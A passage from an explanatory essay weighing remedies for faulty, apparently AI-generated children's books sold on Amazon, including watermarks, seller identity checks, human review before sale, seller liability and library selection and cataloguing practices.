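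If a picture file carries a machine-readable mark, Amazon could still detect it at upload and compare it with the seller's declaration, which would be fairer than guessing from style. But a seller can often remove a mark by taking a screenshot or saving the picture in another format, and plain text is much harder to mark reliably than a picture. A missing mark would therefore not prove that the material was made without AI, and most printed pages would carry no readable mark.

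### Checking who the seller is

Amazon could verify every seller of children's books and publish the seller's real name or registered company. That would make it harder for people whose accounts were closed to return under a new name, and would let parents see when one person had written 90 books on 90 subjects.

The evidence that identity checks improve books is weak. Johns gave an interview to *The New York Times* about the 445 books and evidently had nothing to hide. A passport check can show who uploaded the Moon book but not whether that person can explain the Moon's phases. Pen names also have legitimate uses. A teacher who writes a memoir may not want pupils to find it, and an author may write picture books under one name and horror under another.

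Identity checks can also lock out honest people. K W (2026) complains of rejected IDs and locked accounts in *Authors, we're almost at 100 signatures*, a petition update from April. A petition with fewer than 100 signatures is weak evidence, and some signatories may have had other problems with their accounts. The complaint is still plausible, because Amazon requires the name and country on the account to match the ID, and a seller who runs out of attempts can't try again. A sensible compromise would be for Amazon to verify sellers of children's nonfiction privately, allow pen names, and show buyers how many other books the same account has published.

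### Reading some of the books before sale

Amazon could also have people read children's nonfiction, which would cost less than the size of the company's catalogue suggests. If 10,000 new children's titles arrived in a month and a reader spent half an hour on each, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about 31 full-time readers. Nonfiction alone would need fewer readers, although print-only books would add to the total.

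In half an hour, a reviewer can notice animals merging with trees, a misspelled word on the cover, or a rabbit that makes its own clothes, but can't verify an encyclopedia. A subject expert would still have to catch the error on the page about the Earth's shadow.

A random sample would be cheaper but would leave most of the books unread. It would be better for the readers to examine the first children's book from each new seller, then a few later ones at random. Sellers who produce books in bulk tend to use the same tools and instructions each time, so one bad book is a strong reason to check the others from that account. With a limit of two titles a week, the readers might be able to keep up.

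The objections are serious. Somebody at Amazon would have to decide what is true about evolution, the causes of a war or a living politician, and a company with so much of the market could keep a book from most of its readers. Amazon could limit its reviewers to plain faults, such as deformed pictures, broken puzzles and statements that any standard reference book contradicts. Review would also delay publication, and a three-week delay would hurt a small independent author more than a large publisher. Reviewers would reject some good books, so authors would need to be able to appeal to a different person before a book is removed, except where a child could get hurt.

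This remedy has an advantage over labels and identity checks because it examines the book itself. It would catch a bad book written by a person and pass a good one written with AI, and nobody would have to prove who or what wrote it.

### Making sellers pay for errors

Texas can fine a textbook publisher for knowingly breaking its rules because the publisher has signed a contract with the state. A family that buys a bad book from Amazon has no such contract and can usually get only a refund. Amazon describes Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) as a service, not a publisher, which puts the responsibility on the seller.

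American law gives buyers little more. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher was not liable and had no duty to check the book's facts. A court is therefore unlikely to award damages for an error about the Moon's phases. The case concerned only the publisher, so a seller who is also the author might have less protection. Federal law also generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it is less clear how far that protection would extend to a company that prints the book.

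Legislators could create a new duty, but there is a good reason for the existing caution. If authors could lose their savings over any factual error, many careful people would stop writing nonfiction for children, while a seller abroad with no assets would carry on. Lawsuits are also poorly suited to small harms, because parents are unlikely to hire a lawyer over them.

Amazon could achieve some of the same effect through its own terms. It could require sellers of children's nonfiction to promise that a person has read the whole book and checked its facts, and it could hold back the first few months' royalties until the complaint period has passed. A promise alone would do little, since publishers in Texas certified history books that were faulty. The delayed payment would matter more to somebody who lists two books a week and hopes a few will sell. It would also hurt honest authors who need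 the money, and Umstattd's cases suggest Amazon would have to explain its decisions much better than it does now.

### Library and school selection lists

Librarians and teachers already use recommended book lists and professional reviews to choose books, and parents can use the same lists. Unlike a marketplace, a list includes a book only after someone who knows children's books has read it. Sellers can't get a book listed by making declarations about it, and nobody has to accuse an author of using AI.

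Lists leave out many good books. A self-published picture book in a minority language may never reach a reviewer, and most books from small presses may not either. Reviewers work more slowly than sellers who can issue two titles a week. Public lists can also become political, as the Texas suitability rules have. Most people buying gifts on Amazon don't consult a list.

Library purchasing doesn't always provide this protection either. Eklund's library system had already bought the rabbit book when she read it, and the distributors that carried Bold Kids titles sold them as non-returnable. She identified warning signs that any buyer can look for: no named author, no professional reviews, and signs of self-publishing such as printing on demand. Each is also true of some good books, so these signs justify looking inside a book before buying it, but not rejecting it.

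University libraries have begun to set policies for books like this. *Robots in the Catalog* (Echols and Oliver, 2026) describes two approaches. A library can return the book to the supplier without cataloguing it, or keep it and describe the known or presumed AI involvement in the summary note, which most library search systems display first. The note helps readers and keeps the book available, but it is risky to state that a living author is presumed to have used AI. A children's library would do better to use the note for faults that a librarian has found in the book, such as a wrong fact about rabbits, because the author can check and correct them.
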